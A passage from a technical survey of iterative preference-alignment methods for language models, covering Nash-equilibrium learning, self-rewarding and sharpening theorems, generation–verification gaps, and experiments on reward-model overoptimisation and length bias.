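| IPO, one pass | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 64.2 | 57.9 |
| Iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 60.2 | 56.9 |

The Qwen figures are better evidence for refreshing because all methods kept the penalty for leaving the current policy at 0.002. On Llama, INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated quickly after the sixth round. COMAL avoided this partly by raising the penalty from 0.002 to 0.1 at that point, while the competing methods used one value or the other throughout.

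COMAL's advantage was less clear when GPT-4 was the judge. The Llama model trained with COMAL scored 53.5 on AlpacaEval, against 51.6 for INPO and 50.6 for iterative IPO, but iterative IPO led on Arena-Hard by 43.8 to 41.3. Abandoning the original reference did little damage to scores on general benchmarks, and the grade-school mathematics score went from 77.0 before training to 77.5 after.

However, these tests did not involve cyclic preferences. The judge averaged the win probabilities of two Bradley–Terry reward models with equal weight, and a single Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the resulting probabilities. If one output's two scores exceed another's by d_1 and d_2, the average of σ(d_1) and σ(d_2) exceeds 1/2 exactly when d_1 + d_2 is positive. The sum of the two scores therefore ranks all outputs, and the Nash policy always picks the output with the highest sum.

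A smaller experiment used a judge that compares outputs directly and whose preferences could in principle be cyclic. The best checkpoint of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with COMAL had a win rate of 51.3% against INPO's best checkpoint and 55.9% against iterative IPO's.

The step sizes are also far larger than the theory covers. The inner-loop theorem never applies to an η above 0.71, whereas a penalty of 0.002 means η = 500. An exact round with η that large would usually put nearly all the probability on one output, so the results depend on training that changes the model much less than the formula would.

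### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods avoid the inner loop by predicting the next opponent. Optimistic multiplicative weights assumes that win rates will change again as they have just changed:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp( η·(2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})) ).

Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase, the latest policy converges linearly to a Nash policy of the original game. The proof assumes that some Nash policy gives every output a positive probability and that η times the largest winning margin is below 1/2. It does not require the Nash policy to be unique. An earlier proof did, and it allowed the initial phase to be exponentially long.

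The new bound is polynomial, but it grows with m²/q⁶, where m is the number of outputs and q is the smallest probability in the limiting Nash policy. Since q cannot exceed 1/m, this factor is at least 10²⁴ for a thousand outputs. Progress can be slow even near the solution. In the lopsided game with η = 0.3, small deviations shrink by only about 0.2% per round, so a tenfold reduction takes almost 1,200 rounds. The proof assumes exact preferences.

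Multi-turn conversations complicate the game because each answer influences what the user asks next. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2026) optimize each policy to win across all steps of a conversation. Their method, OMPO, uses optimistic mirror descent and needs on the order of 1/ε policy updates to reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, while plain mirror descent needs about 1/ε² in the single-turn game. Each update may require many comparisons.

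The next table covers single-turn methods. The rates for SPPO, magnetic preference optimization and EGPO come from a comparison by Chen, Zhou and colleagues. EGPO takes a trial step and then repeats the step against the trial policy.

| Method | Game solved | What converges | Updates needed for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Original | Average | 1/ε² with standard learners |
| SPPO | Original | Average | 1/ε² |
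| Direct Nash Optimization | Original | Average | – |
| Nash-MD, INPO | Penalised | Latest policy | 1/ε² for INPO in the original game, with β proportional to ε |
| Magnetic preference optimization | Original | Latest policy | 1/ε² |
| COMAL | Original | Latest policy | No rate for the refreshes |
| EGPO | Original, with small β | Latest policy | 1/ε |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Latest policy | log(1/ε) after the initial phase |

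### Learning the game from samples

These rates assume that the win probabilities are known. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to fit a model of pairwise preferences to the data by maximum likelihood and then solve the game that this model defines. If the fitted probabilities are within e of the truth for every pair, the resulting Nash policy wins at least 1/2 − e of its real comparisons. However, accuracy on every pair is a severe coverage requirement for text. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues assume a known preference model, while a 2024 analysis by Ye and colleagues covers online and offline learning when the true model belongs to a finite class.

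When a learner sees only the outcomes of individual games, last-iterate convergence is slower than convergence of the average policy. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) cites proofs that the best possible error after t games is of order t^(−1/2) for the average policy but t^(−1/4) for the latest one, if the bound must hold with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 10,000 games for the average policy and 100 million for the latest one.

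The paper shows that the gap disappears if the learner also sees what its opponent played. Preference data meet this condition because the developer has both outputs of every comparison. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves the bound's dependence on the number of possible actions to the best achievable, up to logarithmic factors. For a language model, each possible response is an action, so even the optimal bound is useful only if the responses share some structure.

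### Several objectives and safety constraints

Circling can also occur when every objective has its own Bradley–Terry score. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies how to maximise helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average safety score above a threshold. The standard primal-dual method adds the safety score to the objective with a weight λ, which it raises when the average safety score is below the threshold and lowers when it is above. This can create a cycle in which a high λ makes the model overcautious, λ falls in response, the model becomes unsafe again, and λ rises.

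In their optimistic version, the policy and λ each take a trial step based on the other's previous value, and then the actual step based on the other's trial value. For exact updates, Li and colleagues prove that

KL(π⋆‖π_t) + ‖λ⋆ − λ_t‖² ≤ constant·ρ^(t−1), with ρ < 1,

where π⋆ and λ⋆ are the optimal policy and weights. The latest policy itself converges, at a linear rate. The proof assumes bounded scores, a reference that gives every output some minimum probability, and at least one policy that satisfies all constraints with room to spare.

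For neural networks with sampling and approximation errors, the latest policy reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood is proportional to the error per step divided by 1 − ρ, so slower convergence also means a larger final error.

In a two-output example, one output has a helpfulness score of 1 and the other 0, but the constraint limits the helpful one to 30% of draws. The reference already produces it 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. With both step sizes at 0.6, the optimistic method converges to the reference while the plain method oscillates. A linear calculation suggests that the plain method would also converge if the step size for λ were below about 0.24, because the KL penalty damps the oscillation. Optimism therefore allows larger steps here, but the example does not show that convergence requires it.

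The language-model test has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with large step sizes chosen to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic method scored higher on both helpfulness and safety, but the scores came from the same models that supplied the training signal. Its implementation extrapolated only the update of λ, so it does not match the algorithm in the theorem.

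### Random answers and poor raters

A Nash policy may answer the same question differently each time. Its defenders argue that any fixed choice would be arbitrary when preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of rater. Each type has one strict preference and is otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences together form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a reward model gives one output a marginally higher score, and a policy that maximises the score always produces that output. When the rare type makes up 32.3% of raters, this output loses about 66% of its comparisons with one of the others. The Nash policy stays close to an even split between the three outputs and changes smoothly with the shares of the three types.

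The contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the usual reward-based policy would also give the three outputs probabilities of 37%, 30% and 33%.

Swamy and colleagues also argue that a randomised policy avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy, which is true when preferences form a cycle but not when people simply disagree. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the Nash policy always gives that answer and never satisfies the other 49%. If people are split exactly in half, every policy is a Nash policy, including one that always sides with the same half. A developer who wants to serve minorities needs a different objective, such as the bargaining compromise that can result when each group curates separately.

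The other objection concerns who does the judging. If most raters prefer flattery to accuracy, the Nash policy flatters, and its 50% guarantee only means that it pleases those raters. Defenders can point out, as Swamy and colleagues do, that merging two populations that agree on a Nash policy leaves that policy in place, which helps when developers reuse datasets. Munos and colleagues add that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which outputs the raters happened to compare. These properties help developers use the raters' judgements fairly, but they don't correct wrong judgements, so the choice of raters matters as much as it does under a single score.

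## Proofs for models that judge their own outputs

A developer can avoid choosing raters by letting the model judge its own outputs. The model then receives no outside information, so it cannot learn anything new about people's preferences. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain that such training might still help because a model may be better at recognising a good response than at producing one, and training can narrow this gap. They use the term "sharpening" for training that moves probability towards the responses the model itself rates highest.

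### Log-probability as a reward

Their proofs use a very simple self-rating, the log-probability of a response under the starting model:

r(y) = log π_0(y).

A language model can easily compute the probability of any given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. The usual shortcut, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token at each step and can miss it. Suppose a response starts with token A with probability 0.4 or token B with probability 0.6. After A the rest is certain, while after B there are three equally likely endings. Greedy decoding picks B and produces a response of probability 0.2, half that of the response starting with A. Huang and colleagues show that greedy decoding always succeeds if the most probable response has a probability above 1/2, so sharpening a model to that point makes this response easy to obtain.

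To test whether the most probable response is a good one, Huang and colleagues had seven models generate 50 responses per prompt on six tasks and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This often beat greedy decoding. On competition mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher log-probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones. However, raw log-probability favours short answers, because every extra token lowers it. The theory for language models avoids this problem by assuming that all responses have the same length.

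### Repeated exact rounds

With this reward, the usual formula for the target policy becomes

π_0(y)·exp(log π_0(y)/β) / Z = π_0(y)^(1+1/β) / Z.

If the latest model serves as both judge and reference in every round, the policy after T exact rounds is proportional to π_0^p, where p = (1 + 1/β)^T.

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. Raising probabilities to a higher power preserves their order, so the top output never changes. The model also collapses faster than it would under a fixed external score, because each round multiplies the log-odds between two outputs by 1 + 1/β, while a fixed score with a moving reference adds the same amount each round.

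In the running three-output example, the starting model's favourite is the worst output. Two rounds at β = 1 raise its probability from 0.60 to 0.94 and cut the expected score from 0.50 to 0.06. For a small update strength η, one round changes the average quality of the outputs by approximately

η·Cov(log π, quality),

where the covariance is taken over the model's own outputs. A small step therefore helps only if the outputs that the model favours tend to be the better ones.

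### How many samples sharpening takes

A real learner works from samples, so it has to draw the top response before it can learn to favour that response. The relevant coverage coefficient C is the average, over prompts, of 1/π_0(y⋆), where y⋆ is the top response to the prompt. C can be very large for long responses. If each of the 100 tokens in the top response has probability 0.9, the whole response appears about once in 37,600 draws.

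Huang and colleagues analyse two algorithms. One draws N responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest log-probability and fine-tunes the model on these. By Markov's inequality, at most a share C/N of prompts have a top response rarer than one in N, so to succeed on all but a share ε of prompts the learner needs N to be about C/ε. If other responses may keep a total probability of δ, the number of samples over all prompts is of order

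C·log|Π|/(δε²),

up to logarithmic factors.

For constant δ, this is close to the best possible. Huang and colleagues prove that any learner that draws a fixed number of responses per prompt needs on the order of C·log|Π|/ε² samples in the worst case, again up to logarithmic factors. In the hard case, most prompts are uninformative. Each of the few informative ones has M almost equally likely responses, except for one with probability 2/M, and the learner needs on the order of M draws to identify that response. A variant that adjusts the number of draws to each prompt is not subject to this bound and reduces the factor 1/ε² to 1/ε.

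The other algorithm is reward distillation with log π_0 as the reward. It needs only two responses per prompt, but it works poorly when the most likely response is only slightly more likely than the next. If the top two have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, β must be below about 0.019 for even the exact target to give the more likely one 90% probability. The first algorithm picks the more likely one whenever both appear among the N draws. However, reward distillation can be combined with an exploration bonus like XPO's. This replaces C with a measure of the model class's structure that is sometimes much smaller.

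### The self-rewarding theorem

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to many rounds. In each round, the current model generates n pairs of responses and trains on the differences between its own log-probabilities, with itself as the reference. In practice, self-rewarding language models are typically prompted to grade their own answers instead, and their gains level off after the early rounds.

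The central quantity is the policy condition number,

κ_t = E[ 1/π_t(y_t⋆) ],

where y_t⋆ is the top response of the round-t model and the average runs over prompts. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same response to a prompt, and it is large if the model spreads its probability widely. In the squaring example, κ falls from 2 to 1.52 and then to 1.16.

For a single round, Fu and colleagues state that, on some hard problem, the new model gives its own top response a probability of at most 1/2 on a share of prompts of at least the order of

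√(κ_0·log|Π|/n).

For T rounds, with β at most of order 1/√n, they bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of at most 1 − δ. Up to logarithms, this share is at most of the order of

(1/(γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with T. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding works because repetition removes the influence of a poor starting model.

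The proof begins with one round. The model learns the differences in log-probability with an error of order 1/√n on sampled pairs, and carrying this error over to the top response multiplies it by √κ_{t−1}. Dividing by γδ gives the share of prompts on which the new model lacks confidence. On those prompts 1/π_t(y_t⋆) is still at most 1/c, so averaging over all prompts gives a recursion of the form

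κ_t ≤ M + K·√κ_{t−1}, with M = 1 + 1/c.

K shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The square root flattens out, so the right-hand side is a contraction above its fixed point U. A sequence that starts above U therefore approaches it geometrically, with a contraction factor of about 1/(1 + √(nc)).

### What the bound says about repetition

The theorem concerns the model's confidence rather than the quality of its answers, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer satisfies it perfectly. Fu and colleagues describe an early stage in which the model becomes consistent and a later stage of efficient statistical learning. The reward in both stages is the model's own log-probability, so neither stage uses human preferences.

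Even as a statement about confidence, the theorem gives little credit to repetition. The minimum that defines c includes round 0, and the revised version of February 2026 keeps this definition. On every prompt, the starting model therefore gives its top response a probability of at least c. The inverse of that probability is at most 1/c, and so is the average of these inverses, κ_0. Hence

√κ_0 ≤ 1/√c,

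and the term that fades with T is never larger than the permanent one, even after a single round.

Suppose the starting model gives its top response a probability of 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 0.01 on the rest, and that this probability never falls below 0.01. Then κ_0 is 2.98 and 1/c is 100, so the fading term starts at 1.7 and the permanent term is 10. Infinitely many rounds would lower the bound by only 15% in this example, and by at most half in general. Quadrupling n halves the bound, so one round with 4n pairs has a guarantee at least as good, up to logarithms, as any number of rounds with n pairs each.

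The same inequality undermines two further claims. Fu and colleagues say that suppressing the starting model's influence takes about log(cκ_0)/log(1 + √(nc)) rounds, but cκ_0 is at most 1, so this number is never positive. The recursion's fixed point U is also larger than 1/c, so the recursion allows κ to rise from its starting value, even though the definition of c already keeps κ at or below 1/c in every round.

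Excluding round 0 from the definition would not fix the theorem, because the theorem would then assume that the first update makes the model confident to level c on every prompt, which is most of what it is supposed to prove.

The one-round lower bound has a different problem. The proof establishes Huang and colleagues' result, that the new model often gives too little probability to the starting model's top response. The theorem instead refers to the new model's own top response. It is stated for every algorithm, but it fails for one that ignores its samples and returns a model that gives one fixed answer with probability 1.

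The version for linear policies has a further difficulty, because each exact update multiplies the weights θ by 1 + 1/β. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the weights grow by a factor of 101 per round, or about a million over three rounds. Realizability requires the model class to contain all these policies. The linear bound increases with the logarithm of the largest permitted weights, so allowing for more rounds loosens it.

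For exact updates, a short argument does show that low initial confidence soon stops mattering. If the top response leads every other by at least γ in log-probability, then raising π_0 to the power p leaves all other responses together with at most

e^(−γ(p−1)) · (1/π_0(y⋆) − 1)

times the probability of the top one. For the 100-token response above and a lead of γ = 0.1, seven rounds at β = 1 are enough to bring its probability above 1/2, and at β = 0.1 two rounds are enough. The model then confidently gives the response it favoured from the start, whether or not people like it.

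### The generation–verification gap

A more useful quantity is how well a model's judgements pick out its better outputs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for any generator f and verifier g. Let J(f) be the average quality of the generator's outputs, such as the share of correct answers. The verifier gives each output a weight w, and the reweighted model produces outputs in proportion to f·w. The generation–verification gap is

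gap(f, g) = J(reweighted model) − J(f).

For a single prompt, the gap equals Cov(w, quality)/E[w], so it is positive exactly when the verifier tends to give better outputs more weight. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap is the gap divided by the room for improvement, which is 50 points in this example, so it equals 20%.

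A model that judges through a separate prompt can also change which of its outputs is most likely, which judging by log-probability can never do. For example, if two outputs have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge accepts them 30% and 90% of the time, their probabilities among accepted outputs become 1/3 and 2/3.

Song and colleagues measured the gap without any training, to separate the quality of the judgements from side effects of fine-tuning. They used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each one. Depending on the method, it labelled an answer as correct or incorrect, reasoned before giving a score, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

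On grade-school mathematics, the smallest models mostly had gaps near or below zero. When models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap for Qwen-2 was 1.6% at 0.5 billion parameters, 10.0% at 1.5 billion, 13.7% at 7 billion and 14.3% at 72 billion. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises monotonically with pretraining compute, and conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of that compute. Their results include exceptions, such as Qwen-1.5, whose relative gap was 6.9% at 4 billion parameters but 5.5% at 7 billion. The trend also did not always hold for instruction-tuned models or for the absolute gap. When one model judged another, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank as the generator improved, presumably because a better generator's errors are harder to detect.

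The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point for all models, including Qwen-2-72B, which answered 41% correctly. A model that has not learned a fact can hardly check it. Sudoku solutions are easy to check and can be hard to find, but a model gains from this only if it can carry out the check. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2-72B solved 9% and had a gap of 17 points, while most smaller models had gaps near or below zero.

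### Repeated rounds with an imperfect judge

Song and colleagues then trained each of four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the answers it had accepted, and repeated the process. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for all sizes. The chance that at least one of k answers was correct rose over the rounds for small k but fell for large k. Part of the first round's gain in the two smaller models came from following the required answer format better, which the gap does not measure.

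Accuracy can rise while the range of correct answers shrinks. For example, suppose a model initially solves every problem half the time. On 80% of problems, the judge's choices multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 per round. On the other 20%, the judge prefers a wrong answer, so its choices divide those odds by 1.5 per round. Assume also that each round is exact and the judge does not change.

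| Rounds completed | Average accuracy | Chance that at least one of ten answers is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 56% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 66% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 79% | 83% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% |

The judge's mistakes make occasional errors permanent. The gap closes more slowly in this calculation than in the experiment, probably because the calculation treats each verdict as partly random. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, one exact round removes everything it rejects, and the gap is zero from then on. Song and colleagues found that the larger models' verdicts on a given answer usually varied very little.

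They also replaced the judge of the 7-billion-parameter model. When they checked its answers against the true ones, the chance of at least one correct answer among many no longer declined. It still declined when the 72-billion-parameter model was the judge, because that model also accepted wrong answers on some questions. A stronger judge therefore does not prevent the decline if it makes systematic errors.

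Two recent theories describe how such loops level off. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) treats each round as maximum-likelihood training on outputs that a reward accepts, and derives finite-sample guarantees for the expected reward. It identifies a feedback loop in which a better model has more of its outputs accepted and so has more data for the next round. For example, if a reliable checker accepts only correct answers, 10,000 draws yield 100 training examples from a model that is right 1% of the time and 1,000 from one that is right 10% of the time. This growth must end because the acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%.

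Sun et al. (2026), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, instead model the whole course of training using the gap between a language model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. They fit this theoretical model to experimental results to estimate where self-improvement will stop. The estimate describes the fitted training run and would not rule out further gains with a different judge.

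### When outside information is necessary

When the model is the only judge, the results of the training loop depend only on the starting model, the prompts and chance. For example, one population may prefer output A to B, while another prefers B to A. A starting model that gives A a probability of 0.6 leads to the same distribution of results for both populations. If the final model produces A with probability q, it produces the preferred output with probability q for the first population and 1 − q for the second. The average over the two populations is 1/2, regardless of how many rounds the developer runs or how well the model reasons.

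Outside comparisons break this symmetry even if they are noisy, because a majority vote over enough independent comparisons recovers the population's preference. If the judges all make the same mistake, their errors are not independent, and more comparisons only reinforce that mistake.

Self-judgement is more promising when the starting model already contains the answer in some form. The rules of Sudoku determine the solution, so a model that knows the rules needs computation rather than new information. It is less clear whether a model already contains human values. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on preference judgements made by an AI, here the model itself. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes that pretraining on internet text encodes human values as directions in the model's internal representations, and that a constitution, a written list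 of principles included in the prompt, selects the directions that matter for these judgements. In Young's linear model, whether the training improves alignment depends on how well the selected direction correlates with human values.

A constitution can therefore help by making the model judge along a better direction than the one it follows when it generates. But the model's judgements alone cannot reveal this correlation, because measuring it requires some information about what people value. A modest set of human comparisons could provide that information if the outputs being compared vary in the features people care about.

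Sun et al. find that final performance depends little on when a limited amount of external data is added, so having such data may matter more than its timing. The kind of data also matters, because even a perfect judge can only select from what the model generates, whereas a human-written solution gives the model an example to learn from directly.

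## Experiments that repeat the rounds

To measure progress towards people's true preferences, an experiment needs a source of those preferences. Human raters are expensive, so some researchers use a large reward model in place of people and train the policy against a smaller model trained to imitate it. They can then use the large model to compute the "true" score of any output and see when the policy begins to exploit the smaller model's errors.

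### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the annotator. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters that had already learned from worked examples to follow instructions. In each round, the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. A proxy reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these labels, and the policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

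In the first round the policy over-optimised, and its gold score turned negative once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at that divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had shrunk. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages showed only part of the problem. The distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

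Training the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round it has four times as much data, which helps. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions also did far better than the first round's proxy, which was trained on the same number. So the choice of policy that generates the compared outputs also matters, as the coverage theorem of Kim and colleagues predicts.

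Combining the proxies from successive rounds helped less than pooling the data. Averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

The choice of starting policy mattered most for avoiding failure. Restarting every round from the supervised model was the most robust option, though it limits how far the policy can improve. Runs that continued from the latest policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy gave steady improvement on average but could not recover seeds that had failed badly. The comparison is confounded by training length, because a continued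 policy has trained for 24,000 steps by the end and a restarted one for 6,000.

The restarted runs resemble the setting of Kim and colleagues' theorem, with a fixed reference and new labels from the true judge in every round. The main difference is the KL weight of 0.0001. At that weight, the penalty for a divergence of 200 is only 0.02 points of score, and in the exact solution an error of 0.001 in an estimated score gap would change the odds between two outputs by a factor of 22,000. The results therefore depend heavily on when training stops.

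Wolf and colleagues also consider a theorem from performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they are later applied to. If its conditions held, the theorem would guarantee that the reward model converges at a linear rate to one that is optimal on the outputs it leads the policy to produce. One condition is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. They point out that PPO generally violates this condition.

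### Why the training judge's score is not enough

Outside such simulations, researchers often have only the judge's own scores. Let r̂ be the judge's score and r the score that people would give. With a moving reference and a small update strength η, one exact round changes the average of r̂ by about η·Var(r̂) and the average of r by about η·Cov(r̂, r). A variance is never negative, so the judge's average rises whatever the judge measures. This rise confirms that the optimisation works, but people's average score rises with it only if the covariance is positive, and the covariance can change sign as the policy moves.

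For example, suppose three outputs start with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People score them 0, 1 and 0. The judge scores them 0, 1 and 1.5, because the third is long and the judge likes length. Exact DPO with β = 1 and a moving reference then gives these averages:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
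| People's score | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The loop converges as the theorems guarantee, but to the responses the judge rates highest. A second evaluator would reveal this only if it lacked the judge's bias toward longer responses, which many automatic evaluators share.

### Models that grade themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B in three iterations. The first was supervised training on seed data, and the other two were rounds of DPO in which the model was prompted to grade its own answers. The final model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, and it also became better at grading. The self-rewarding theorem of Fu and colleagues does not cover grades obtained by prompting.

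*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added length control. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4% and 34.9% over three rounds, but only to 35.5% in the fourth. The paper's own method, which also trains the model on its evaluations of its own judgements, reached 39.4% in the fourth round, up 4 points from the third. This suggests that the original method levelled off partly because its judge stopped improving, though both sets of scores come from the same outside evaluator.

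*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found that the length-corrected win rate fell in the third self-judged round, both for its own method and for a prompted judge. Every round used the same prompts, and the paper suggests that new prompts might have prevented the fall.

### Checkable answers

A judge with access to the correct answers avoids much of this problem. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference and added a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the winning solutions. The first round reached 73.1% accuracy with that term and 61.8% without it.

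Over four rounds, accuracy on new test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. This outside measure is strong because the test problems also have known answers. But it checks only final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning can still count as correct.

Pang and colleagues also ran a control that Kim and colleagues' language-model experiment lacked, in which they doubled the data for a single round by drawing more solutions from the starting model. This gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two rounds, so the fresh solutions in the second round probably helped. Two rounds with a moving reference also halve the effective KL weight, which is another possible explanation, but the team had tried half the weight when tuning the first round and had not preferred it.

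If training were exact, one round of DPO would remove every wrong answer on the training problems, because a correct solution always wins its comparison. The theorems treat each prompt separately, but the remaining errors in these runs are on problems the model has never seen. Useful pairs also become scarcer as the model improves, so in the last two rounds Pang and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied, to try to get enough wrong solutions.

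### More rounds, longer answers

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the total amount of training data constant and varied the number of rounds. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote new instructions and answered them, and a separate reward model, PairRM, ranked the answers. Using more rounds, with less data in each, raised benchmark scores and made training more stable. However, each round replaced the reference, so additional rounds also weakened the effective penalty, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the weaker penalty from the other effects of adding rounds.

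Answers also grew longer. Even in a single round, training on the model's own answers instead of other models' raised the average length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 8.8 points, but by only 2.9 after correcting for length. Further rounds made the problem worse. Shen and colleagues suspect that a model's own answers to a prompt are too similar for the reward model to rank reliably, while the DPO loss still forces the policy to separate them.

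Their remedy is to change the loss on each pair to

−log σ( β·(s − (1 + α)·s_ref) ), with α > 0,

where s is the log of the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser, and s_ref is the same quantity for the reference. They also add a term that raises the winner's probability. Leaving that term aside, an exact round with Bradley–Terry preferences gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1+α)·exp(r(y)/β).

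This explains why the answers get shorter, since longer answers tend to have lower probabilities and a power above 1 penalises them. The same power also shifts probability towards answers that were already likely while the model learns from the judge, so in exact training the model would lose variety faster than with ordinary iterative DPO.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new loss reached a length-corrected win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO with the same prompts and reward model, and its answers were slightly shorter. Shen and colleagues chose which round to report by its win rate on Arena-Hard, one of their test benchmarks, so the scores on that benchmark are somewhat inflated.

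### New outputs without new preferences

Iterative DPO often beats ordinary DPO even when both start from the same human comparisons. This is puzzling, because a preference model fitted to those comparisons adds no new information. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) investigates the cause in a controlled experiment with Pythia-2.8B. A preference model of the same size was trained once on the dataset and then labelled new outputs for three rounds. A larger gold reward model, built on Mistral-7B, scored the results.

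The table averages the win rates against the supervised model and against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 63.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3, labels from the policy's implied scores | 66.8 |
| DP3O on the fixed dataset | 68.0 |

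About six of the nine points gained from iteration thus came from having a separate preference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a model makes better use of the same data. When they assigned the training labels at random, DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while the separate model stayed at chance level. They attribute the difference to the policy's much larger output layer. But both models also train the large network beneath that layer, so the difference may come more from how training proceeds than from what each model could represent.

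The proposed method, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but replaces each human label with a blend of that label and the preference model's predicted probability. It closes half the gap to iterative DPO in 58% of the training time. It is unclear whether the gold model also relabelled the training pairs, as the main text states, or was used only for evaluation, as an appendix states.

Reusing one preference model across rounds can make the policy worse when the model's labels are poor. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO's win rate against the supervised model was 24%, 19% and 17% after successive rounds, while ordinary DPO stayed at 52%. A judge that chose at random should have left the policy near 50%. The preference model had probably learned a consistently wrong preference from the noise, and each round reinforced it.

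*TPMM-DPO* instead flips labels anew in each round. A 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, scores the outputs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4.1-nano compares the results with the supervised model's answers. The paper proposes averaging the weights of all models so far, with learned coefficients, and using the merged model as the next reference. A bonus for evenly spread coefficients keeps the average from settling on a single model. The first round is the same for both methods.

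| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2, plain | Round 3, plain | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
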